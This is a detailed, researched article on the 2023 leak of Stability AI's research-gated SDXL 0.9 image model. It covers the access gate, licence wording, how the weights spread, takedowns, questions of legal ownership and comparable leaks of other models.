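# The 2023 leak of Stability AI's SDXL 0.9 image model

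## The model, the research licence and the access gate

SDXL 0.9 is an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, developed by Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generators. On 22 June 2023 the company offered the model's files to researchers who applied for them, under a licence for non-commercial research only. In early July the files leaked and spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders also supply copies to one another. Stability AI openly released the successor, SDXL 1.0, on 26 July.

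A text-to-image model learns from a large collection of pictures and captions. The result is a file of weights, billions of numbers that software uses to turn a new description (a prompt) into a picture. Anyone who has the file can run the model. A developer can keep control by holding the file on its own servers and letting people send in prompts over the internet. It can also publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight even if a licence restricts its use. Stability AI chose gated access for SDXL 0.9, which meant people could download the weights only after the company had approved their application.

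### How SDXL 0.9 works and what it runs on

SDXL is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2024) describe two models that work in sequence. Both work on a compressed version of the image, a grid of 128 by 128 points, which another component expands to 1024 by 1024 pixels. The base model composes the picture. The refiner then adds some noise to the result and removes it again, following the same prompt, to sharpen fine detail. The developers trained the refiner on only the lightest 200 of 1,000 noise levels, so it can polish a nearly finished picture but is not meant to compose one.

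The refiner is optional but improves detailed backgrounds and human faces. Podell and colleagues asked people to pick their favourite among pictures from four models. They chose SDXL with the refiner 48.4 per cent of the time and the base model alone 36.9 per cent. They chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the company's earlier open models, less than 8 per cent of the time each. The wide gap between SDXL and the earlier models probably explains much of the impatience for the files.

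In its June announcement, Stability AI gave the base model's size as 3.5 billion parameters (roughly, the count of numbers in the weights) and the two-model pipeline's as 6.6 billion, which leaves about 3.1 billion for the refiner. A July guide from Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, wrongly gives 6.6 billion for the refiner alone. The beta version, which Stability AI had opened to users in April, was a single model of 3.1 billion parameters.

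Stability AI's minimum specification for SDXL 0.9 was a Windows or Linux computer with 16 GB of memory and an Nvidia GeForce RTX 20 graphics card, or better, with at least 8 GB of video memory. Many people who play video games own such a machine, so the hardware did little to limit who could run the model once they had the file, although 8 GB of video memory was tight. At four bytes per number, 3.5 billion parameters fill 14 GB, which matches the 13.9 GB file that one approved user reported in *How long will pass the request?*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, the website that hosted the weights. At two bytes per number, they still take up about 7 GB, nearly all of an 8 GB card. Another participant got the model to work on such a card only with low-memory settings and without the refiner.

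### Three routes to the model

Most people could use SDXL 0.9 only through hosted services, which gave them images but not the model's weights. It was available immediately on Clipdrop, Stability AI's website of image tools. Users of the company's API and its image-generation app, DreamStudio, were due to get access on Monday 26 June. The company also named NightCafe, an outside service, as another provider.

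Researchers could apply for the weights on Hugging Face. Everyone else would have to wait for the open release of SDXL 1.0, which Stability AI was targeting for mid-July but had not confirmed. The Decoder's *Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion XL 0.9* conflated the two releases and gave mid-July as the date for the research weights. The project's release notes, preserved in ecosyste.ms' *Generative Models by Stability AI*, date the research release to 22 June and the open release to 26 July.

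Stability AI said the research stage would last for "a limited period to collect feedback and fully refine the model" before the general release. The company did not present the stage as a way to keep the model from people who might misuse it, and it had already promised to publish the successor within weeks. Podell and colleagues, writing about the same family of models, argue against closed development altogether because outsiders cannot check a closed model's performance, build on it, or assess its biases impartially. The research licence did rule out some harmful uses, including surveillance. But by the company's own account the gate was a step towards an open release, so it is a poor test of how well a gate designed for safety would work.

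### How the gate worked

The system described in the March 2026 version of *Gated models*, Hugging Face's documentation for gated downloads, may differ in detail from the one used in 2023. But the form Stability AI used closely matches the description, and Hugging Face lists early access to research models as one use of the feature.

An applicant first needed a Hugging Face account. Stability AI asked people to log in with an academic email address, though the release notes specified only an organisation's address. The model's page showed the heading "Researcher Early Access", the text of the licence and a short form. The form's fields survive in a user's copy of Stability AI's model card (the page that describes a model). The form had fields for an organisation, the nature of the research, a link to a CV, website or code page, and any other comments. The applicant then ticked a box to accept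 the licence and promise to use the software only for non-commercial research.

The form sent these answers to the model's owner, along with the applicant's username and email address. By default, Hugging Face approves every request immediately. If the owner has switched on manual approval, the request waits until the owner accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user cannot ask again. Stability AI evidently began with manual approval, because applicants described requests that stayed pending for days. One approval gave access to both the base model and the refiner. Approved users could then download the files in a browser while logged in, or from a script with a token that identifies the account.

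Neither the announcement nor the form set out criteria for approval. In *How long will pass the request?*, one participant relayed that an applicant with a Stanford address had got access within two hours, while others waited a week or more. Another worried that the company might overlook universities whose addresses do not end in ".edu", but later reported getting access. These anecdotes, some of them second-hand, do not establish how Stability AI chose applicants. By 11 July, after the leak, the company was accepting all applications, according to Civitai.

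The thread is also the best available evidence of demand. Hugging Face's list of discussions for the base model shows 91 replies to it, compared with 19 for the next busiest. Many replies are a line long ("waiting too"), some people posted several times, and one used the thread to promote video tutorials, so the reply count doesn't show how many people applied. It suggests, though, that interest far exceeded approvals in the first weeks. Some participants had research plans, such as testing fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a released model to new subjects or styles. One participant wanted to show the model's quality in YouTube videos.

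Several people did not want to wait for Stability AI to give them access, and asked whoever got it first to share the weights. One participant offered the file to anyone who could help with installing it. Others asked whether sharing the weights would be legal, or replied that it would break the agreement.

The gate could not have stopped an approved user from passing on the weights, because the download was an ordinary file that could be copied. An owner can block a user at any time, even after approval, but this only prevents further downloads from the page and does not affect copies the user already has. Hugging Face gives owners a report of everyone who has requested access, with names, email addresses and times. It describes no feature that marks each user's copy, so owners can see from the report who had access but not whose copy has turned up elsewhere. Stability AI's code used a separate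 software library to put an invisible watermark on finished images, which was a way to recognise the model's pictures but not to trace who held the weights.

One participant in the thread wrote that their research organisation had given them the weights while their own application was still pending. Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to whole organisations, so its records would not have shown that this person had the model. The handover may still have been within the rules, since an employer could accept the licence on its own behalf.

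### The terms of the licence

Once the file was on a user's disk, Stability AI had only legal means of controlling its use. The company's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* opens by defining "Software" to include models and model weights. According to the text, people agree to the terms by using the software, but whether that can bind someone who never accepted them is a separate legal question.

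Under Section 1, the licensee may use and reproduce the software and create derivative works from it, free of charge and anywhere in the world, "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". The permission is revocable and personal to the licensee. Without Stability AI's prior written consent, the licensee may not distribute, publish, host or otherwise make available the software, the weights or anything derived from them. On an ordinary reading, that includes fine-tuned versions. The licensee also cannot extend the licence to someone else by passing on a copy of the agreement with the weights.

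Section 2 of the licence forbids using the software for commercial, production or military purposes, for surveillance or biometric processing, or in any way that infringes other people's rights or breaks the law. The ban also covers data that the software produces, so a licensee could not sell the pictures. The licence also forbids circumventing any security measure or usage restriction.

The licence agreement does not define research, and Stability AI seems to have understood the term broadly. Its model card's list of possible research areas includes the study of generative models and their biases, but also the "generation of artworks" and applications in creative tools. A hobbyist who made pictures at home for no money could plausibly have claimed to be following the terms. The firm limits were the bans on commercial use and on sharing the files.

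Under section 7, the licence ends automatically if the user breaches any of its terms, and Stability AI can end it at any time by giving notice. The restrictions in section 2 continue to apply afterwards. Section 7 does not require a former licensee to delete the files, but anyone who kept using them would no longer have the company's permission. Under the remaining sections, Stability AI gives no warranty, and the user must cover the company's losses from claims arising from the user's access or breach. California law governs the agreement, and any lawsuit must be brought in San Mateo County.

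### A second version of the text

A different version of Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* survives on another Hugging Face page, named "testing-gate". Most of the text is the same, but the two versions differ on the points most relevant to a leak.

| | Official model page | "Testing-gate" page |
|---|---|---|
| What "Software" covers | Programs, algorithms, code, software, models and model weights | Programs, algorithms, code and software |
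| How a user accepts | By using the software | By clicking "I Accept" or by using the software |
| What a user may do for non-commercial research | Use, reproduce and create derivative works | Reproduce, distribute and create derivative works |
| What a user may not pass on without consent | The software, the weights, derivative works and the licence | The licence and the rights under it |

Under the "testing-gate" wording, a person who passed the weights to a fellow researcher could have made two arguments in their defence. The first is that weights are not "Software", because the definition does not name them. This is open to doubt, since a court might well treat a file of weights as software in the ordinary sense. The second argument, which looks stronger, is that the grant allows distribution for non-commercial research. The official text rules out both arguments.

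Stability AI may have noticed the gap and tightened its licence, perhaps because of the leak. Some details fit this explanation. The official text still includes an instruction to attach an attribution notice to any copies "that you distribute", which makes little sense alongside a ban on distribution and looks like a remnant of a more permissive draft. The "testing-gate" page has a blank template in place of a model card, which is consistent with a trial run. Multimodalart's *License, tags and diffusers updates* (2023) shows the page's owner with the labels of Hugging Face staff and of Stability AI's organisation on the site, so someone helping to set up the gate may well have created the page.

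It is unknown which wording the first applicants accepted in June. Neither version has a date, and an early draft could have sat on a test page without ever applying to an applicant. The only dated event is from 9 July 2023, when an account in Stability AI's organisation added a licence file to the refiner's page (palp, 2023, *Add LICENSE.md and update README.md*). The entry does not establish that the wording changed that day. The user's copy of the model card has the stricter wording, but it also refers to the SDXL technical report, which came out on 4 July, so the copy is at least twelve days newer than the gate.

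## How the weights spread and how Stability AI responded

### The leak and its unknown source

The SDXL 0.9 files appeared on torrent sites about two weeks after Stability AI began giving them to researchers, most likely on Thursday 6 July 2023. Decrypt, a technology news site, dated the leak to a Thursday, and Civitai began its running guide to the model the next day. Taken literally, an undated Aituts newsletter from that week, *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month*, puts the leak on 5 July. It said the leak happened "one day ago" and that New York City's law on automated hiring had taken effect "yesterday", and enforcement of that law began on 5 July. However, newsletter writers often draft items a day or so before they send them.

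The model was meant for testing in the cloud, as Decrypt reported, but Stability AI had also offered the weights to researchers from the first day, so by July there were legitimate copies outside the company. In the thread *How long will pass the request?*, one applicant noticed that the official page's download counter stood at 349, and another later put it at 1,625. The thread has no dates and one person can download a file many times, so these figures do not show how many people had the model. But both comments come before the thread's first link to an unofficial copy.

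No contemporary source identifies who made the torrent, whether it first appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan or somewhere else, or how the weights got from the gated release into the torrent. They may not have come from an approved applicant. Civitai wrote that "a number of testers and community creators" had early access, and at least one research organisation was sharing the files internally.

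### How much there was to copy

Aituts gave the size of the leaked model as 91.3 GB, which takes about two hours to download at 100 megabits per second, a fast but ordinary home connection speed. The model itself is much smaller. At two bytes each, its 6.6 billion parameters fill about 13.2 GB, which would download in roughly 18 minutes. SDXL 1.0 has the same parameter counts, and its files total about the same size. In *sd_xl_base_1.0_vae_fix*, webui lists a base model of 6.94 GB and a refiner of 6.08 GB.

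The 0.9 files were somewhat larger because the base model used four bytes per number. An unofficial copy on Hugging Face, fr12's *SDXL* page, lists the base model at 13.9 GB and the refiner at 6.08 GB. Together they come to about 20 GB, or 27 minutes of downloading. In a beginner's guide in *sdxl-0.9-usage*, NathMath wrote that readers needed only these two files to make pictures.

Most of the other 70 GB was probably duplication. The history of *stable-diffusion-xl-base-0.9* (snowkidy, 2023) shows that a user copied the base model's whole page to another address on Hugging Face on 9 July. The copy includes four versions of the image decoder, which expands the compressed image into a full picture. They come in two file formats, each at two levels of precision, and total about 1 GB, though 167 MB would be enough.

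If Stability AI stored every part of both models in the same four versions, alongside the two single files, a complete copy would be about 98 GB. Many torrent programs use "GB" for a slightly larger unit, 2^30 bytes, which would make the total about 91. The match with the torrent's size suggests that it held everything on the two gated pages, and so that the files came, directly or indirectly, from someone with access to those pages. This is only an inference from one component of one copy, and no list of the torrent's contents is available to check it.

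### Running the leaked model

People with the files also needed software that could run them. AUTOMATIC1111, the most popular program for running Stable Diffusion at home, did not yet support SDXL, and Aituts reported that the developer was rushing to add it. The newsletter recommended ComfyUI, a free program in which users connect the parts of a model in a diagram. ThinkDiffusion's *What is the SDXL model* pointed readers to SD.Next, which looks and works much like AUTOMATIC1111.

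By 26 July AUTOMATIC1111 could load the model, but it handled the refiner badly. It didn't pass the compressed image straight to the refiner, so users had to generate a finished picture, switch models by hand and feed the picture back in, which loses some information. In a Reddit thread that lashman started the day SDXL 1.0 came out, one person who had tried this complained that the refined picture looked very different from the original.

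Stability AI gave 8 GB of video memory as the minimum for SDXL 0.9, but several people in lashman's thread had run it on cards with 4 or 6 GB. One had run it with 2 GB, although a single picture took nearly two hours and froze the computer. By then anyone could get the weights from the official page, so these reports do not show how many people were using leaked copies.

After the leak, Civitai warned that malicious files were circulating under the model's name. The main risk was the .ckpt format, an older way of storing weights that can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only data. Civitai told readers that SDXL would come only as safetensors and that they should never open a suspicious .ckpt file, and Aituts gave similar advice. Neither reported what the malicious files did or whether anyone had opened one.

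Avoiding .ckpt files was sound advice, but it did not remove the risk for someone who downloaded a full copy from a stranger. snowkidy's copy of the official page also contains .bin files, which can carry code in the same way. People outside the gate also had no easy way to check a download against the official files.

### Stability AI's response

In the company's first known reaction, Stability AI staff member Joe Penna joked in a Reddit thread about the leak, "Am I proud of y'all, or... opposite of proud?" Aituts quoted the remark, along with another commenter's view that leaking a model instead of releasing it was "a beautiful tradition".

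The company nevertheless asked Hugging Face to remove copies. In an undated exchange in *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member multimodalart told a user that Stability AI had reported infringing content and that Hugging Face would make the user's repository (the storage area for a project's files) private. The user could make it public again by removing SDXL and could keep the other models it held.

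The staff member asked for a "force-push", which overwrites a repository's history. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a repository, so an ordinary deletion can leave a file available in an older version. The user replied only that they had deleted the folder with the SDXL files, and the staff member closed the case. The same account's *sdxl* page later offered files labelled 0.9 again, next to those for 1.0. The file labelled as the 0.9 base model is exactly the same size as the refiner, so it may be a mislabelled duplicate.

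Another copy came back faster. In the thread *How long will pass the request?* on the official model's page, someone posted a link to an unofficial copy elsewhere on Hugging Face. Another participant soon found that the link no longer worked. A third then announced that the repositories were back "with auto-aproval enabled", so the person who ran the unofficial copy had put it behind their own access form, which let everybody in. It is unclear from the thread who had taken the first version down.

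While copies were disappearing and reappearing, Stability AI relaxed its own access rules. Civitai wrote in its log for 9 July that the company had released 0.9 to everyone, "with restrictions", though Civitai had seen no official announcement. In its log for 11 July, Civitai wrote that downloads again required an application, but that Stability AI was accepting every one. Stability AI had therefore screened applicants for at most 17 days, from 22 June to 9 July.

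Applicants noticed that access had become easier to get. One participant in *How long will pass the request?* was given access after applying "as an end user", without claiming to be a researcher. NathMath told beginners that getting the model had become "unprecedentedly effortless". In late July, a user on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that approval was instant and "basically not a hurdle".

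Stability AI does not seem to have explained either step. Once the torrent was circulating, approving only some applicants mostly held back people who were willing to follow the rules, and an official download at least gave them genuine files. After the form stopped screening applicants, it still collected each person's details and their agreement to the licence. While the form was gone, the licence file that appeared on the refiner's page on 9 July would have been the obvious way to show downloaders the terms. That is a simpler explanation for the new file than a rewrite of the terms in response to the leak, though both could be true.

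Civitai was more cautious than the people posting copies on Hugging Face. It had uploaded the model to its own site but said it would not open access until Stability AI authorised it. Civitai depended on Stability AI's future models for much of its traffic, which may have given it a reason to wait that anonymous uploaders lacked.

On 12 July, the day after Civitai recorded the form's return, Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. His written testimony, in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, does not mention the leak, SDXL or staged releases. The hearing was about copyright, so the omission is weak evidence of how seriously the company took the leak. Brooks told the senators that Stability AI releases its flagship models openly "with appropriate safeguards", and listed several. Some, such as removing unsafe images from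 the training data, shape the weights and so apply to any copy. Others, such as filters that block unsafe prompts and images, run on the company's own services, so they do not affect people who run the model at home.

### The delay and the release of SDXL 1.0

When the weights leaked, Stability AI was planning to release SDXL 1.0 on 18 July. Before that date, Civitai reported that the company had said this release might be "something between 0.9 and 1.0", and added that the information changed daily. The open release came on 26 July, eight days late.

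The delay seems to have come from choosing between candidate models, not from the leak. A Hacker News user recalled that Stability AI had recently been testing three successors to 0.9 in parallel to decide which would become 1.0. The testing took place largely on Discord, a chat service, where bots made pictures from users' prompts and people voted for the ones they preferred. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* credits the model to "weeks of preference data" from these experiments and from outside testers. In lashman's thread, Penna said there were hundreds of thousands of votes. Penna also confirmed that voters did not know which model had made each picture, and that the test randomized the pictures' positions and the generation settings.

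If anything, the leak was a reason to hurry the official release, since 0.9 would remain the best model that people could run at home until then. But Aituts found that many users were content to wait for the official version because it would have fewer bugs. One applicant in *How long will pass the request?* saw "no point fine-tuning 0.9" with the public release about two weeks away.

Stability AI announced the release before the weights were available, and people in lashman's thread spent the next hours refreshing empty pages. Penna explained that the announcement was accurate for the hosted services and that the weights would follow on Hugging Face at 12:30 p.m. Pacific time. Several commenters expected the rush to overwhelm Hugging Face's servers, and one suggested that the company share the files by torrent. Stability AI's new licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M, allowed commercial use and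 sharing but still prohibited various harmful uses. In the announcement, Stability AI mentioned 0.9 only as a "limited, research-only release".

In the same thread, Penna advised people to answer claims that 0.9 was better at something by saying that "1.0 was designed to be easier to finetune". The advice made sense only because so many people had 0.9 on their own computers and could compare the two versions. One of them, the Hacker News user who had said the form was no hurdle, was "not sure there's much of a difference".

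Penna also promised a "New base. New refiner. New VAE. And a bonus LoRA!" A LoRA is a small add-on file, made by fine-tuning, that adjusts a particular model's weights to change what it produces, for example by teaching it a person's face or a drawing style. If the new base model's weights were different, a LoRA made for 0.9 might have a weaker or distorted effect on it, and the maker might have to train the LoRA again. The more the two versions had in common, the more of this work would carry over. Some people were training LoRAs on 0.9. Hugging Face's list of discussions for the 0.9 base model includes a tutorial billed as the "First Ever SDXL Training" with a LoRA tool.

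The new VAE, the component that contains the image decoder, did not remain the standard choice for long. Soon after the release, users noticed green and violet streaks around the edges of objects, which had not appeared in 0.9. *Identifying Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 images from VAE artifacts* traces the streaks to the decoder. It compares the two versions' weights and finds that Stability AI changed only the decoder and left the encoder, which compresses images, unchanged from 0.9. In a test on a standard set of photographs, the 0.9 VAE also reproduced the originals slightly more accurately than the new one.

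Stability AI then restored the VAE from the leaked research model as the default in its open successor, SDXL 1.0. *stabilityai / stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0*, a record of changes to the official page by the security company Protect AI, includes the entries "add weights with 0.9 vae" and, later, "Re-instate 0.9 VAE as default VAE".

The change also affected how easily AI-made pictures could be detected. Some users had suspected that the streaks were a deliberate watermark, and Stability AI had not commented, but the streaks were easy to detect. *Identifying Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 images from VAE artifacts* reports a test on 200 SDXL pictures, using a small neural network trained for each decoder. The network for the 1.0 decoder recognised 187 of the pictures that decoder had produced, while the network for the 0.9 decoder recognised 63.

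## What control remained over the leaked copies

### The licence and people who never accepted it

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a law article on the terms that AI companies attach to their models, Henderson and Lemley (2024) contrast this with copyright, which an owner can enforce against anyone. If a researcher whom Stability AI approved in June shared the SDXL 0.9 weights by torrent, and a stranger downloaded them and uploaded a copy to a website, the contract would bind the researcher but not the stranger, who never agreed to it.

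The researcher ticked a box to accept the licence, and most US courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. Under the official wording, sharing the file was a clear breach. But Stability AI would have had to identify the researcher and show a loss. It had given the model away for free and openly released a better one three weeks after the leak, so it would have struggled to quantify the damage. A hacking claim would probably have failed too. As Henderson and Lemley explain, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people with lawful access to a computer system do not break the federal anti-hacking law merely by misusing what they find there. That defence would not protect someone who broke into an approved user's account.

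The leaked file was little help in finding the source. Two users, fr12 (in *SDXL / sd_xl_base_0.9.safetensors*) and Jinouga (in *mySDXL / sd_xl_base_0.9.safetensors*), posted copies of the base model with the same SHA256 fingerprint, a long number computed from a file's contents. The copies are therefore identical, as one would expect if Stability AI gave every approved user the same unmarked file.

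A stranger who downloaded the model by torrent never saw the application form. According to the licence, anyone who uses the software agrees to the terms, but a court would probably want evidence that the stranger knew about them. A licence file inside the torrent might have been enough evidence. Even then, the licence might not apply, because it covers software "made available by Stability AI", which arguably excludes leaked copies.

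Some downloaders may have thought the model was open. ghunkins added the base model to a Hugging Face page on 6 July, the likely date of the leak (*SDXL upload*, 2023). The page was labelled CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a licence that allows sharing and commercial use, and fr12's *SDXL* page had a similar label. The uploaders could not grant rights they did not have, but visitors who relied on the labels would not have known about the research terms.

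The website in the example is not a party to the licence either, so Stability AI could not sue it for breach of contract.

Even against the researcher, a court might refuse to enforce the ban on sharing. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims, that would give a company something like a copyright in material that copyright does not protect. US courts disagree about how far preemption goes. Many follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, and they would probably enforce the SDXL licence too. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in Northern California rejected the social network's contract claims against a company that had copied public posts, because X was trying to control material it did not own. The SDXL licence sends disputes to courts in San Mateo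 County, which is in the same federal district, although other judges there do not have to follow that ruling. Henderson and Lemley think a non-commercial clause has a better chance of surviving preemption than a ban on competing models. The ban on sharing is more vulnerable to preemption because it directly restricts copying.

These arguments remain largely theoretical. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms.

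### Whether anyone owns the weights

If copyright protects the weights, copying them without permission is infringement, even by a stranger who never read or agreed to the licence. If it does not, Stability AI has no copyright claim, and the licence grants little, since it gives permission "under Stability AI's copyright interests".

Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect weights in the United States, because it requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. The user says what the picture should show, but the machine determines how it is made. Henderson and Lemley see training similarly. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. They add that copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation, and that weights are a functional part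 of a calculation.

Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A developer could still point out that courts protect compiled software, even though it is also a string of numbers that a machine produces and few people can read. The difference is real but may not settle every case. The Copyright Office registered an AI-generated picture, "A Single Piece of American Cheese", after the applicant showed how they had controlled the placement of each piece, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*. Stability AI would have to show comparable creative control over the weights, which would be hard for a model with 3.5 billion parameters. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that an author must be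 human. The ruling supports Henderson and Lemley's premise but does not decide whether a developer's choices in training amount to authorship.

The company could instead claim rights in the selection of training data, but developers mostly gather and filter data automatically, and a model is not a copy of the collection. It could also claim rights in the code that runs the model. Copyright probably protects that code, but people could run the leaked weights with other programs, such as ComfyUI.

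A developer might also argue that the weights contain memorised works that it owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because it would help artists who accuse AI companies of storing their works in models. The argument would have been especially awkward for Stability AI. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the company defeated a claim by the picture agency Getty Images in London because the court found that its model's weights did not contain copies of protected works. That case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

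Ownership of model weights was still unsettled in August 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent and calls copyright in weights unlikely. It relies on Henderson and Lemley for this, so it adds little independent support.

Trade secret law can apply to a stranger who knows that someone obtained the information improperly, but only if the information is secret. Henderson and Lemley write that a claim over widely shared material depends on an enforceable contract requiring secrecy. The SDXL licence banned sharing but had no confidentiality clause. By 9 July, about three days after the leak, Stability AI was also offering the weights to everyone, which would have ended any remaining secrecy.

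In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected a model's weights under unfair competition law, though it ruled that copyright law did not protect the model. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) describes the dispute between Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the operator of a rival app, B612. Both apps turned users' photos into animated characters. The court found that the two models were highly similar and that the rival had used Douyin's architecture and parameters without permission. This reasoning would apply better to a business that built a leaked model into a competing product than to a hobbyist making pictures at home. In the United States, Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to preempt most unfair competition claims of this kind.

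Terms that a court might not enforce can still influence people. Henderson and Lemley point out that companies may comply to avoid a long lawsuit. Civitai held back its copy until Stability AI gave permission. Source Code Bulgaria published a fine-tuned version of SDXL 0.9 called FFusionXL-09-SDXL. Its licence, in the names of Stability AI and Source Code Bulgaria, repeats the research terms and adds that commercial users need a separate licence from Source Code Bulgaria. The original terms forbade publishing a modified model without Stability AI's written consent, and it is unclear whether Source Code Bulgaria had it.

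### What takedowns could reach

Hugging Face could remove a copy of the weights without settling whether Stability AI held copyright in them. When multimodalart, a Hugging Face staff member, told a user to delete the SDXL files, they cited the site's content policy and referred to Stability AI's "alleged intellectual property". US law gives hosts a reason to cooperate, because prompt removal after a valid copyright notice can protect them from liability for what their users upload. A site also loses little by removing one person's copy.

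However, an uploader can contest a takedown notice, and then the weakness of the copyright claim matters. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests over unofficial copies of its language model LLaMA. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

Finding every copy is also difficult. A host could block files with the same fingerprint as the original, but even a harmless conversion changes the fingerprint. For example, Alexandr German uploaded a half-size version of the base model that should make nearly the same pictures but has a different fingerprint.

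Takedowns have even less effect on a torrent, because removing a website's listing leaves the downloaders' copies in place. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a developer can work with distribution sites to stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies.

Several unofficial copies stayed on Hugging Face long after the leak. ghunkins's page was online in June 2024, Jinouga's in October 2024 and fr12's in early 2025. rdcoder's *sdxl* page still listed the base model in June 2025, almost two years after the upload. Whether any of these copies remained online in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

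There is no evidence that Stability AI reported the surviving pages, so their survival does not prove that takedowns failed. The company had little reason to look for them after it released SDXL 1.0. In April 2025, Stability AI still required an application form for access to SDXL 0.9 on its own page, which showed 553 downloads in the previous month.

### Safeguards in the weights and in the software

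Training-data filtering, one of the safeguards Ben Brooks described to the Senate, carries over to leaked copies. In a March 2024 comment to a US government agency, which Henderson and Lemley quote, Stability AI repeated that it filters out unsafe content. Neither statement mentions SDXL 0.9, so how much its training data was filtered is uncertain.

Fine-tuning can teach a model what the developer filtered out. It takes a fairly small set of new pictures, and people can share the result as a LoRA. Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose. Henderson and Lemley found no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to openly released weights, although researchers were working on methods to make such changes harder. Filtering therefore limits what people can easily do with an unmodified copy, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to train the model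 further.

The invisible watermark was not part of the leaked weights. *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images* traces it to Hugging Face's software for running SDXL and to Stability AI's own code, so a copy run in other software might produce unmarked images. The watermark was also a fixed 48-bit message, the same for every user.

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez 2023) describes a method for adjusting an image model so that all its pictures carry a hidden message. Unlike a mark that separate software adds, this one stays with the model if the weights leak. Stability AI could in principle have given each approved researcher a version with a different message, and pictures from a leaked copy might then have been traced to the researcher who received it. The company would have had to prepare and store a separate version for each researcher.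 The mark would not have stopped the copying, and modifying the weights might have damaged it.

### Withdrawing a model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account, add a filter or shut the service down. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had used its model to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, as Henderson and Lemley recount. Stability AI had the same power over people who used SDXL 0.9 through Clipdrop. It could also replace the model there with a newer version for every user at once.

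Revoking the research licence would not have stopped the leaked copies from working on other people's computers. Stability AI also could not see what people were doing with them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers do not normally observe how models are used on other people's machines, so they may not know when there is a reason to intervene.

Stability AI also could not correct copies people had already downloaded. When it restored the older image decoder in SDXL 1.0, people with the faulty version kept it until they chose to download the replacement. But keeping old copies can also help researchers. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire their closed models, which makes it harder for other researchers to repeat earlier experiments. A researcher who kept the SDXL 0.9 weights could still repeat an experiment from July 2023 on the same model.

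## How the case compares with other restricted releases

Three other AI models reportedly leaked in the year before SDXL 0.9 did: the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022, an anime image generator from the subscription service NovelAI in October 2022, and Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, like SDXL 0.9, were research releases that required approval, while NovelAI had not offered its weights to anyone.

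### The first Stable Diffusion

Stability AI had used a research stage before, with Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that Hugging Face would host the weights for researchers with access and that a public release would come "soon". ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* put the number of researchers at just over a thousand. Willison's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022) dates the public release to 22 August 2022.

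Stable Diffusion's developers limited the weights to academic researchers as a precaution against misuse and harm, according to 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*. Stability AI later gave a different reason for restricting SDXL 0.9. Stable Diffusion also came with a classifier that blocked unsafe images, but ActuIA reported that users could disable it, so the restriction on access was the main barrier to misuse by people running the model at home.

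The access restriction may have failed within days. According to *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, the model "was reportedly leaked on 4chan prior to its release date" and people there used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The entry gives the date as 17 August, five days before the public release. The reports are plausible but thinly sourced. The entry cites only a TechCrunch article. ActuIA also described an early leak and nude images, but it may have relied on the same article, and Stability AI does not seem to have confirmed the leak.

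People reportedly abused an earlier leaked model almost at once, though everyone could download it a few days later. Stability AI still chose a similar restricted release for SDXL 0.9. Perhaps it expected to avoid a leak this time, or thought a leak shortly before an open release would do little damage.

### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI, run by the company Anlatan, sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, and customers could use it only through the company's website. NovelAI's source code leaked in a data breach on 6 October.

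A takedown notice from Anlatan (2022) supports the view that this was a security failure. The company told the code-sharing site GitHub that a user was linking to its leaked software and had copied some of its server code. The original code was in a private repository that the user had no permission to access. Anlatan also said it had already caught the same user distributing its "model and development code". It did not explain in the notice how the files first got out, and the user may only have passed on what someone else took.

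There were no applicants to screen, so better screening could not have prevented this leak. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well gated access works, but it shows that weights kept on a company's own servers can also leak.

Anlatan was still trying to get copies removed almost eight weeks after the breach. Its notice, which GitHub published on 30 November, lists one repository and 23 forks (copies of a repository under other users' accounts).

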